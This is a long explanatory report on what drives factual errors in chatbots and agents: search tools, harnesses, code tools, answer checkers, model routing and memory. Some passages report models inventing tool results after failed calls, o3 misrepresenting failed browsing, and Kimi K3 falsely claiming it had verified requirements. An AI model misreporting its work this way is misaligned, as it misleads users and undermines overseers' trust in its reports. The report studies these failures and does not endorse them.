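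Kale's cap of two searches per question can't explain much of the rest of the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model made a second search on only eight questions and got seven wrong, so a higher cap could have added at most about 2 points, while the gap was 24.5 points. The cap may have mattered more for GPT-5 mini, which used both searches on 98 questions and got about 31 of them wrong. Even so, the Google pipeline did better with a single search.

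The choice of questions favoured the Google pipeline. Kale kept only questions that one complete search query could answer, which the annotators could check with Google or Bing. Kale also designed the questions so that the answer would appear in the top one or two results of a standard search, which are the results the pipeline reads. A model with built-in search had to write its own query and could write a bad one. Two snippets would often be too few for the harder questions in TREKBench-Wild.

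Kale's exact-match grading may have widened the gap a little, because built-in search can make models wordier. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) reports that 78.1% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers in one test began with "Based on the search results..." despite an instruction to give only the answer. Of the answers that failed exact matching, 62.3% contained the correct answer. Kale's grading can't have lowered GPT-5's score much on the older questions, where it scored 90.7% with built-in search.

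Kale does not present the comparison as a controlled test of search quality. The margins of error for the Google pipeline are 1.6 to 2 times as wide as 288 questions would normally give, so it may have run on fewer questions. The gap between the pipelines is still much larger than those margins. For simple questions about current facts, an operator can reasonably expect a fixed search before every answer to work better than relying on the model to start the search and write the query.

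### Whether models do best with their own company's tool

GPT-5.4's results suggest that a model works best with the search tool its developer built, perhaps because it was trained with that tool. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) found one model that fits this explanation and one that contradicts it. They wrote a simple harness in which a model could make up to five Tavily searches and open up to five pages. They compared this harness with the developers' own search tools on 200 questions about news from November and December 2025.

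| Right answers | No search | Shared harness with Tavily | Company's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 40.0% |

GPT-5.2 gained 16 points when it used its own company's search tool, while Claude lost 42 with its company's tool. Zhang and colleagues could not control how often these tools searched and can only speculate about the causes. Question difficulty can't fully explain the difference, because both models answered the same questions.

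The table also shows that Tavily can improve accuracy, since it raised GPT-5.2's score by more than 50 points. In the test by Hu and colleagues, it lowered GPT-5.4's score. The difference probably depends on how many questions each model could answer without search. GPT-5.2 could answer only about a fifth of the news questions that way, so there were few correct answers that poor search results could change to wrong ones.

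Some models fail in an unfamiliar harness because they can't operate it. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 44% of the questions, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kimi scored 48%, but might have scored much higher in a harness that accepted its format.

The cap on searches also affected scores. GPT-5.2 scored 62.5% with one search allowed, 72.5% with three and 74.5% with seven. Zhang and colleagues conclude that raising the cap consistently helps, but they base this on the difference between one search and seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 53.5% to 82.0% as the cap went from one to five, then fell to 67.0% at seven. A drop of 30 questions out of 200 is too large to attribute to chance, and a model allowed seven searches can still stop after five, so something else in the set-up probably changed.

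### Snippets, full pages and the harness around them

A search service also affects accuracy through the text it returns. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) kept GPT-5.4, its prompt and its harness fixed and changed only the search service. They compared three services on 100 questions from SealQA-Hard, a set designed to be difficult even with search. Each service returned up to ten results per search, and the model always opened pages through the same tool.

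| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Search-result text per question, in tokens | 8,968 | 5,928 | 3,028 |
| Questions where the results showed the answer before the model opened a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Questions on which the model tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |

The scores are almost identical, but GPT-5.4 answered 44 questions correctly with at least one of the three services and only 10 with all three. Selvam and Ghosh suggest that choosing a service to suit each question might help. However, they ran each service only once. GPT-5.4 might also get different questions right across three runs with Brave alone, so the services may account for only part of the variation.

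The model often answered incorrectly even when its search results contained the right answer. One question asked how many seasons the singer Blake Shelton had won between 2015 and 2023. A snippet from Brave listed all five, but other snippets mentioned his nine lifetime wins, and GPT-5.4 answered nine without opening a page.

These scores may also be lower than the model could have reached without searching. Zhang and colleagues report that the older GPT-5.2 answered 31.9% of all 254 SealQA-Hard questions from memory. Selvam and Ghosh required GPT-5.4 to base its answer on the evidence it retrieved, which could stop it from giving a correct answer from memory. An operator who gives the same instruction to make answers checkable may also lose some correct answers.

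A search service can also do part of the model's work. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) tested one agent on GAIA, a set of questions that often require web searches. The agent solved 57.0% with Brave, 58.2% with Exa and 64.2% with Tavily. Brave supplied extracts from the pages, while Tavily also supplied an answer written by a language model from all the results. Selvam and Ghosh turned this feature off, which may be why Tavily had no advantage in their test. A product that uses the feature depends on a second model, whose mistakes can enter the context as if they were search results.

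Live search results change from day to day, so some researchers use a fixed collection of documents instead. The test *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) provides about 100,000 documents. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) used this test and found that, with the same search method, the open model gpt-oss-20b improved from 47.6% to 52.9% when it could open full documents.

*CORE* (2026) compares three search harnesses on a much larger collection of 553 million documents. GPT-5.4 scored 68.4% with the CORE harness, 56.1% with OpenResearcher and 50.9% with Tongyi DeepResearch. The model and documents were the same each time, so the differences must come from the harness or from chance. The test may be small, since the percentages match 39, 32 and 29 right answers out of 57. CORE is also the paper's own harness. Its lead over OpenResearcher was only 3.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus, which suggests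 the harness matters more when there are more documents to search.

### One search engine for every model

A test that compares models has to keep these differences from affecting the ranking. In the search part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng and colleagues give every model the Brave search engine and the same description of the tool. When a model runs a search, the harness adds the results to the context. The 1,884 questions are mostly about obscure subjects or require several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*.

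| | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% | 4.0 |

The "wrong" column is what remains after subtracting right answers and abstentions. Since all three models searched with Brave, their scores show how well each wrote queries, used the results and judged when to abstain. Gemini 3 Pro got the most answers right and used the fewest searches, while Claude gave the fewest wrong answers.

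The choice of questions could also put Gemini models at a disadvantage, especially the older ones. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, and filtered two of the four question types against Gemini models with search.

Testing models with the same search engine can't show which product is more accurate, because the products use different engines. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that Reddit and YouTube dominate the search results in ChatGPT and Grok but never appear in Claude's. Rankings can reverse when each model uses its own company's search tool. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5.2 by 8 points in the shared harness but lost by 50 points with the companies' own search. FACTS is more useful to a developer who plans to connect a model to Brave, while someone choosing between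 two finished apps needs a test of those apps.

### Faults in the test software

Some measured differences between products come from mistakes in the software that tests them. Pathirage and Srijomkwan checked the code behind their comparison of five commercial products and reported several such mistakes.

The same system prompt, including an instruction to limit searches, was written for all the models, but GPT-5 mini received none of it. This may explain part of the large gap between its search rate and Mistral Small's. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since Grok 4 Fast received the instruction, along with a stray line about extracting "invoice data into JSON", and still searched about as often as GPT-5 mini.

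The harness also cut off answers from Claude, Grok and Mistral at 100 tokens. With search on, Claude, Gemini and Mistral needed a second model call to turn their first answer into an option number and a short reason. For Gemini and Mistral, this second call received neither the question nor the options. If the first call ended before it reached an answer, the second could wrongly record an abstention.

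This may have happened to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The harness recorded 124 searches by Haiku on the news questions, and 79 of them ended in an abstention. In 31 of those cases, the recorded reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, which suggests that the search results never reached the final answer. A reader who saw only the 26% score could conclude that Haiku is bad at using search, when the harness may have lost the search results.

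Gemini's search rate was wrong because the harness counted a search whenever Gemini returned any response. Gemini therefore appeared to search on every question, including those about well-known facts. A rate of exactly 100% should make a tester suspicious, but a counting error that produced a rate of 70% could easily have gone unnoticed.

The harness couldn't parse about 42% of the outputs in a first attempt, mostly because of formatting errors. Pathirage and Srijomkwan added automatic retries, which reduced the failures to 17 out of 4,000 runs. The retries for formatting errors included a stricter instruction, so some final answers came from a different prompt. The researchers had not stored the raw responses, so they couldn't check whether the recorded searches had taken place.

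Other surprising results could have similar causes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 40% with Anthropic's own search might be due to a weak search tool, a low limit on searches or a fault in how the test connected to the tool.

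## Other tools, multi-step loops and answer checking

Operators add other tools for tasks that a search engine can't do reliably, such as multiplying two long numbers or looking up an order in a company's own records. For longer tasks, they let the model call tools many times before it answers. Some also check the finished answer and withhold it if it fails the check. These additions can lower the share of false answers, but they can also cause errors that the model alone would not make.

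### Code for calculation

When a model works out a sum in prose, it predicts digits the way it predicts words and can get one wrong. With a code tool, the model writes a short program, the harness runs it, and the output goes into the context. The arithmetic is then correct, but the model still decides what to calculate and how to use the result.

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) measured how much a calculation tool helps models predict the output of code. The tool fixed 58% of the failures caused by computation errors, but models sometimes made new mistakes even after receiving the correct calculation.

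A program can also run without errors and calculate the wrong thing. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), the very small model Qwen3-0.6B turned word problems into programs. On problems with two operations, 98% of the programs ran and 87% gave the right answer. With four operations, 96% ran but 44% were right, so about half of the problems produced a wrong answer with no error message. Larger models translate problems far better, but a harness that only checks whether the code ran will miss these mistakes in any model.

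Writing code therefore helps most when the model is a good programmer. *SymCode* (2025) reports that GPT-5-nano solved 80% of the problems in one competition mathematics set and 65% in another by writing code, about 12 and 13 percentage points more than with the best prose-based method. Llama 3.2 90B, a weaker programmer, did worse on the first set with the basic version of the code method than with prose.

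The tool can also change how a model reasons. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), access to code reduced errors in arithmetic and algebra, but errors of logic and unjustified assumptions increased in nearly all the models, and fewer solutions were free of errors. A model might, for example, compute a few cases and treat the pattern as proved. This matters much more for an argument that has to hold in every case than for an invoice total. GPT-5 graded the solutions, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

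### An operator's own documents

To let a model answer from an operator's handbooks or contracts, a harness usually splits the documents into passages, finds the ones that best match the question and places them in the context. This removes errors about facts that no model could have learned, such as a customer's delivery date. A useful test compares how a model behaves when the passages contain the answer with how it behaves when they don't. Comparing accuracy with and without retrieval is less informative, because without it the model can only abstain or guess.

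Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, made this comparison with ten questions of each kind. GPT-4o-mini, with no instruction about abstaining, answered all ten correctly when the text contained the answer. When the text was on topic but lacked the answer, it still answered three. When two sources contradicted each other, a case where Hintsanen counted only abstention as correct, it picked a side all ten times.

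A company creates this kind of conflict when it keeps last year's and this year's price lists in the same folder. Removing the old list or marking each passage with its date would probably help more than a better search method, because both lists match a question about prices equally well.

### Invented tool results

A model can also report a result that its tool never returned. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions about fictional internal records, such as a bank account balance. The harness forced the model to call the right tool, which always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model gave either a false value or a false reason for not having one, and nearly all of these responses were false values.

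The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported that it had failed.

| What the tool returned | False responses |
|---|---|
| An error message or a timeout | 0% |
| "OK", with the text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", with an empty result | 8.1% |
| "OK", without the field needed | 14.0% |
| "OK", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", with unreadable characters | 23.3% |
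| "OK", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

An operator could therefore have the harness turn empty or unreadable values into explicit errors before the model sees them. Sethi and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Explicit errors may not be enough for every model, since OpenAI's o3 often misrepresented failed browsing in a test where some tools returned error codes.

They tested a prompt that requires the model to begin each answer with a line saying whether the retrieval succeeded or failed, and false responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined (ready-made software for building harnesses) tells the model what to do when a tool fails. With the prompt from one of these frameworks, CrewAI, the same change reduced the rate from 28.3% to 6.1%. However, every tool call in the experiment failed, so a model that always wrote "failed" would have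 scored perfectly. An operator should also check that the model still uses the results when a tool call succeeds.

Sometimes the model reports a result without any tool having run. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This happened mainly because, when a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the harness delivered the answer and never ran the call. This rule accounts for 462 of the 469 runs of commercial models in which no tool ran. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. The models tested are old, but any harness with the same rule could have the same fault.

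Training may also contribute. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that training a model to reason better made it more prone to tool hallucinations, even when the training used only mathematics problems and no tools.

### How a loop works and how its errors add up

Many tasks need more than one tool call. An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop, usually as follows:

1. The harness puts the task, the instructions and descriptions of the tools into the context.
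2. The model writes some reasoning, which may include a plan, and then either a tool call or a final answer.
3. If it wrote a tool call, the harness runs the call and adds the result or error message to the context.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.
5. The harness delivers the answer.

If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all of them succeed with probability *pⁿ*. Ten steps that are each 98% reliable all succeed about 82% of the time, since 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. A loop can do better than this because each result goes back to the model, which can notice a mistake and fix it. If later steps repair a share *s* of the failures, the probability becomes

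$$\bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-s)\bigr)^n$$

Repairing half of the failures raises the chance of success in the example to about 90%.

Models often fail to notice a mistake that causes no error message. Gurram ran the same tasks twice and, in the second run, secretly changed one detail of the first tool call, such as London to Manchester in a weather query. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the tools accepted every call in the second run, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. In 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, the model never repeated the call with the correct detail.

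Visible failures are much easier to repair. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 192 failure signals in runs by five recent models on command-line tasks. The models usually diagnosed the problem or made a targeted fix, which worked in 116 of 133 cases.

One of their examples shows that a harness's default time limit can determine whether a model completes a task. Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. In each of two harnesses, it ran an image editor with a script that never closed the editor. One harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout, and the model then found the fault and completed the task. The other had no default time limit, so the model received no further response and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output.

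Adding more parts to a loop doesn't always help. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models explore databases and write reports, then scored each report by the share of a list of known facts that it supported. When they replaced Qwen3-Next-80B's full record of its earlier steps with summary notes, its score rose from 32.9% to 35.9% on data from wearable devices, but fell from 31.1% to 25.2% on company accounts and from 20.8% to 14.3% on hospital records. With notes, the model tended to read more data at once, and on the company accounts it stopped earlier.

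### Errors in long research reports

Deep research agents use such loops to search and read for minutes before they write a report. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared conclusions from three of these agents with Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. Depending on the agent and the test conditions, 55% to 75% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, and more than 95% contained at least one that the review did not support, though an unsupported fact may still be true. The reviews supported about 61% of the individual facts in conclusions from OpenAI's o3-deep-research.

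Citations can also be wrong. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that commercial models and research agents invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited, so a report with dozens of links can easily contain an invented one. Even when a link is real, the page may not support the claim. In an earlier test cited in the same paper, the page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. Most of these systems date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

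### One model in several harnesses

If feedback and time limits matter this much, the same model should perform differently in different harnesses. Starace (2026) tested this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* by running five models in three harnesses: a simple loop, one that writes a plan first, and one that splits work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The test questions have short factual answers but require searching, reading files or calculating.

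On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points. Claude's 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a fault in data from Anthropic's API, and counting those runs as failures shrinks it to 14 points. The simple loop also used a different web tool from the other two harnesses, so the structure of the loop may explain only part of the gap.

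Li and colleagues tested more harnesses, using newer models. They measured task completion, not factual accuracy. The table shows the share of 63 difficult command-line tasks that each combination of harness and model completed.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
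| The model developer's own | 49.2% | 55.6% |

Claude scores higher than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but 30 points lower in PI. Neither model does best in its own company's harness on these tasks, although Claude did on the two other sets of tasks. Each pairing of model and harness had only one counted run per task, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found much smaller effects on programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. If about half of the attempts succeed, a 0.3% share still means that harness averages typically lie about 3 percentage points from the overall mean, compared with about 8 points for model averages.

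The difficulty of the task may explain part of the disagreement. Claude Opus 4.7 varied by only 3 points on Starace's easier questions when the faulty runs were left out. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on an older programming test that show the same tendency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses, while the newer Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on a harder test, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code.

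Specific faults probably explain much of the rest. A missing time limit, for example, matters only when a model runs a command that hangs, but it can then make the whole task fail. Two harnesses can also reach the same average score by succeeding on different tasks, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out, so an operator should compare them on the tasks the product will handle.

### Checking answers before release

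A harness can also send each draft to a checker, which may be a second model or a simple program, and release only the drafts that pass. Suppose a share *e* of drafts is wrong. The checker catches a share *r* of the wrong ones and mistakenly blocks a share *f* of the right ones. The error rate among released answers is then

$$\frac{e(1-r)}{e(1-r) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

With *e* = 0.2, *r* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1, 200 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong. The checker catches 140 of these and lets 60 through. It also blocks 80 of the 800 right drafts and releases 720. Users therefore receive 780 answers, of which 60 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 7.7%. The other 220 drafts (22%) never reach users, and 80 of those were right.

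The error rate among released answers falls only if *r* is greater than *f*. If a checker blocks answers at random, *r* equals *f* and the rate doesn't change, although users see fewer false answers because they see fewer answers overall.

As drafts improve, checking also blocks more right answers for each wrong one it catches. If only 2% of drafts are wrong, the same checker blocks 14 wrong answers and 98 right ones out of every 1,000. The harness could have the model revise blocked drafts instead of discarding them, but it would then have to check the revisions too.

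A checker that shares the writer's errors has a lower *r*. If a model has learned outdated information about who runs company X, a second copy of the same model will probably approve the wrong answer. Suppose half of the 200 wrong drafts come from such shared errors, and the checker catches only 10% of those but still catches 70% of the rest. It then catches 80 wrong drafts instead of 140, and 14.3% of released answers are wrong. Asking the same model to check again would mostly catch more of the other errors and few of the shared ones.

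Li and colleagues reviewed 45 command-line tasks that Kimi K3 failed in openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the model finished with a report, and in every report it claimed to have verified all the requirements. In one task, the model had to design a game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. It compared two different frames, found no difference and reported success. When the harness prompted it to check again, it repeated the same faulty comparison, and the grader found 123 wrong pixels.

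### Error detection with and without search

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 models as checkers. They had language models insert errors into accurate texts, for example by changing a date or attributing a song to the wrong writer, and asked each of the 14 whether a text contained an error. An answer of "uncertain" counted as half right, so a model that always gave it would have scored 50%.

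On English texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.3%, while most of the smaller models scored between 50% and 70%. Checking the records of agents was harder, and no model scored above 72.4% in English. These scores can't be used directly in the formula because they combine *r* and *f*. On a test where half of the texts contain errors, a checker with *r* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3 has the same accuracy as one with *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5. With 20% of drafts wrong, the first would withhold 38% of answers and leave 9.7% of the released ones wrong, while the second would withhold 58% and leave 4.8% wrong.

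Qiu and colleagues then gave web search results to five Qwen3 models. On average, the models became better at detecting, locating and correcting errors, and search generally helped more than extra reasoning. The weaker models gained most, but even with search they could still trail the best models working without it. The gains appear in a chart without exact figures. The experiment did not include Gemini or GPT models, so the benefit for the strongest checkers is unknown.

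Search should especially help with mistakes that the writer and checker share, because it gives the checker evidence the writer may not have had. The study offers some indirect support. Models that made fewer factual errors in their own Chinese texts were also better at locating errors in other texts (correlation 0.83), which suggests that writing and checking draw on the same knowledge. But stronger models may simply do better at both tasks, and the researchers did not test whether models miss the specific errors they make themselves.

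A checker's accuracy also depends on how it searches. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that its own checker, which runs detailed searches for each claim, was 83.4% accurate on claims from deep research reports. The best general research agent reached 69.1%, and the best older fact-checking program 58.5%. Letting the research agent search more deeply raised its cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim without improving its accuracy.

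### Abstention enforced by software

An instruction to abstain leaves the decision to the model. Software can make that decision instead. Hintsanen tested a gate of this kind. It calculates

$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}$$

where *A* is how far three answers to the same question agree, *P* is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and *C* is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. If *S* is above 0.55, the harness withholds the answer. Each question therefore needs at least four answers, which makes it several times more expensive.

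The main test had 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds, and used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The correct response to 40 of the questions was to abstain. The table gives the share of all 50 questions that each model answered falsely or answered when it should have abstained.

| | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Gate only | 24% | 20% | 18% |
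| Instruction to abstain only | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The gate failed mainly when the sources disagreed. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o still answered seven of the ten questions of this kind. A model that always picks the same side gives consistent answers, and the words in those answers appear in one of the sources. In these cases *A* was at least 0.67, *P* at least 0.46 and *C* at least 0.26. Even these minimums together give an *S* of 0.54, just under the limit.

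The instruction did better on these questions but made the two newer models decline one of the ten questions they could have answered. Adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing for those models but prevented one false answer from GPT-3.5-turbo. With only ten questions of each kind, a model that made no errors could still have a true error rate of about 25%.

Hintsanen also tested 100 general questions without any supplied text. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 of them when instructed to and on all 100 with the gate. But any answer counted as a failure, even a true one, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. The result shows that software can enforce abstention when a weak model ignores the instruction, but not that the gate can tell true answers from false ones.

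Gurram tested a simpler safeguard, a program that withheld an answer after a second tool error or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers, and false answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8% of all tasks. Withholding as many answers at random would have reduced them to 37.1%, so most of the improvement came from answering less often. About 49% of the answers that users still received were wrong.

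The rule about numbers did harm. List numbering and parts of dates also triggered it, and only 24% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers.

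## Routing, memory and serving changes that users do not see

An operator who adds a search tool or an answer check knows that the product has changed. Users often don't, because the name on the screen stays the same. One name can cover several models, several amounts of reasoning, a different context for each user, and servers that run the same model in slightly different ways. If *r_k*(*u*) is the chance that the product handles question *u* with set-up *k*, the chance that the user receives answer *y* is

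$$P(y \mid u) = \sum_k r_k(u)\, P_{\theta_k}(y \mid s_k, m, u)$$

Here *θ_k* is the weights of the model in that set-up, *s_k* is its system prompt and *m* is whatever the product has stored about the user. A company can change any of these without changing the product's name. An error rate for one model therefore applies to the product only when it uses that model with the same prompt and settings.

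### The GPT-5 router and its fallback models

After GPT-5 launched, OpenAI kept training the router that chose between its fast model and its reasoning model. The training signals were how often users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. Only the last signal measures accuracy directly. Some users may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one, so training on the other two could make the router choose the more accurate model less often.

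OpenAI's SimpleQA results without web access give an idea of how factual accuracy changes when a user reaches a usage limit and a mini model takes over. In the table, OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is interpreted as a share of all questions, and the last column is the remainder.

| GPT-5 model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking (reasoning) | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| gpt-5-main (fast) | 46% | 47% | 7% |
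| gpt-5-thinking-mini (fallback for the reasoning model) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The fallback model gives less than half as many right answers as the reasoning model, but also fewer wrong ones, because it declines about half of the questions. If a router randomly sends 80% of such questions to the fast model and 20% to the reasoning model, the product gets 47.8% right and 45.6% wrong. If the fallback replaces the reasoning model, the product gets 41.2% right and 42.8% wrong. A company that reported only the percentage of all questions answered wrong could present this as an improvement.

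### How ChatGPT selects models now

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free plan and of Go, its cheapest subscription, to a reasoning model. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, these users got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default, even for complicated questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* objected that people expect faster to mean better, when with AI the opposite is often true. In OpenAI's tests of the earlier GPT-5, the fast model's share of false claims was about twice the reasoning model's.

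Paying users kept access to the reasoning models, but from March 2026, GPT-5.4 mini replaced GPT-5.4 Thinking when they reached their limit for it, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*. The mini model wasn't in the model menu, so these users couldn't select it to check how well it answered. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* described a setting that let company administrators send reasoning requests in automatic mode to a mini model, although employees could still select the full model manually.

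In August 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for instant answers and deeper reasoning. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a slider that let subscribers set the amount of reasoning. Free users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a "Think" button. By late November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed the following arrangement.

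| What the user has or selects | What answers |
|---|---|
| Free or Go, with or without "Think" | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Paid plan, "Latest", from Instant to the highest thinking level on the plan | GPT-6.2, or GPT-6 Sol where the older menu remains |
| Paid plan, GPT-5.6 Sol selected by name | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
| Pro plan at $200 a month, after the weekly GPT-6 Pro limit | GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort |
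| Any thinking level, after its limit | Possibly "another available model" |

Most ChatGPT users now choose the amount of reasoning themselves, and automatic changes happen mainly when they reach usage limits. ChatGPT Business is an exception because it has a setting that lets ChatGPT add reasoning on its own when the user has selected Instant. In voice conversations, the voice model can use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or work through harder questions.

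Even a careful reader of OpenAI's pages can't always tell which model is answering. The 7 October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* lists GPT-6 Luna, not GPT-5.6 Luna, as the model for free users. On 16 October, according to the same notes, GPT-6 Pro gained the ability to split a task among several agents, so a test from September describes a different system with the same name. Users can avoid such changes by selecting an older model, but only until OpenAI withdraws it. In November, Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that OpenAI was about to withdraw that model as GPT-6.2 arrived.

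### How far two models of one family differ

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna share a version number, and a user who moves between a paid and a free account switches from one to the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares both with their predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant, on three sets of difficult prompts. A language model with web access checked the answers for factual errors.

| Reduction in factual errors compared with GPT-5.5 Instant | Sol | Luna |
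|---|---|---|
| Prompts that call for many facts | About 60% | About 30% |
| Conversations in which users had reported an error | About 60% | About 30% |
| Difficult medical, legal and financial prompts | About 60% | Over 60% |

If GPT-5.5 Instant made 100 errors on the first set, Sol would make about 40 and Luna about 70, so Luna's error rate is roughly 75% higher than Sol's. The two are close on the medical, legal and financial prompts. According to OpenAI's announcement, Sol reduced the number of answers with at least one error on those prompts by 68% and Luna by 62%, which makes such answers about 19% more common with Luna. Sol has a clearer lead on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' use of chatbots, with a score of 54.0 to Luna's 44.1, but that score also depends on qualities other than factual accuracy.

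These comparisons come from OpenAI, which sells both models. It chose prompts on which models often fail, so the results don't show the error rate in everyday use. The second set consists of conversations in which a user noticed a mistake by an earlier model. If many of these came from GPT-5.5 Instant, almost any replacement would look better on them, because they were selected for that model's mistakes. This affects the comparison between Sol and Luna much less, because the selection wasn't based on either model's failures.

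The same caution applies to the move to GPT-6.2. *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026), citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the new model hallucinates much less than GPT-6 Sol on questions where users had reported errors. The two models have similar error rates on other factual questions and on difficult medical, legal and financial ones. An update that reduces errors only on previously reported failures may do little for a user with a new question.

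One model name can also refer to two versions. After the August update, GPT-5.6 Sol was a newer release in ordinary ChatGPT conversations than in Codex, OpenAI's programming product, or in its Work mode for longer tasks. OpenAI calls them the August and July versions in its documentation.

### What memory adds to the context

Memory lets a chatbot use information from earlier conversations without changing its weights. The harness stores notes or past chats outside the model and places some of them in the context of a new chat. This added text then affects the answer, as the system prompt does.

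Stored memory can correct an answer or make it wrong. The standard rate of value-added tax is 19% in Germany and 20% in Austria, so a note about where a user lives lets the model give the right figure. If the user has moved since, the same note leads to the wrong one. Or suppose a user wrote to the chief executive of company X in January 2026, before a new one took over in March, and asks in December for help with a second letter. The old name may now be in the context, and a model that already has a name is less likely to search.

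Standard factual tests can't show the benefit of stored memory, because their questions have the same answer for everyone. They could show harm, but they usually start from an empty conversation. Two results from tests without stored memory suggest how the harm could arise. Le Jeune and colleagues found that many models were worse at rejecting a false claim when the user stated it confidently, and a memory can preserve such a claim. Fan and colleagues found that some false references came up again later in the same conversation. If the harness carries old answers into new chats, their errors could return there. Neither result shows how often stored memory causes these errors.

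The context also varies between users and over time. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes how OpenAI extended personalisation in May, first to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web and later to other plans. The same default model could therefore receive more personal context for one user than for another. In August, OpenAI gave ChatGPT better information about the user's local time, which should prevent some date errors like those in the Home Assistant case.

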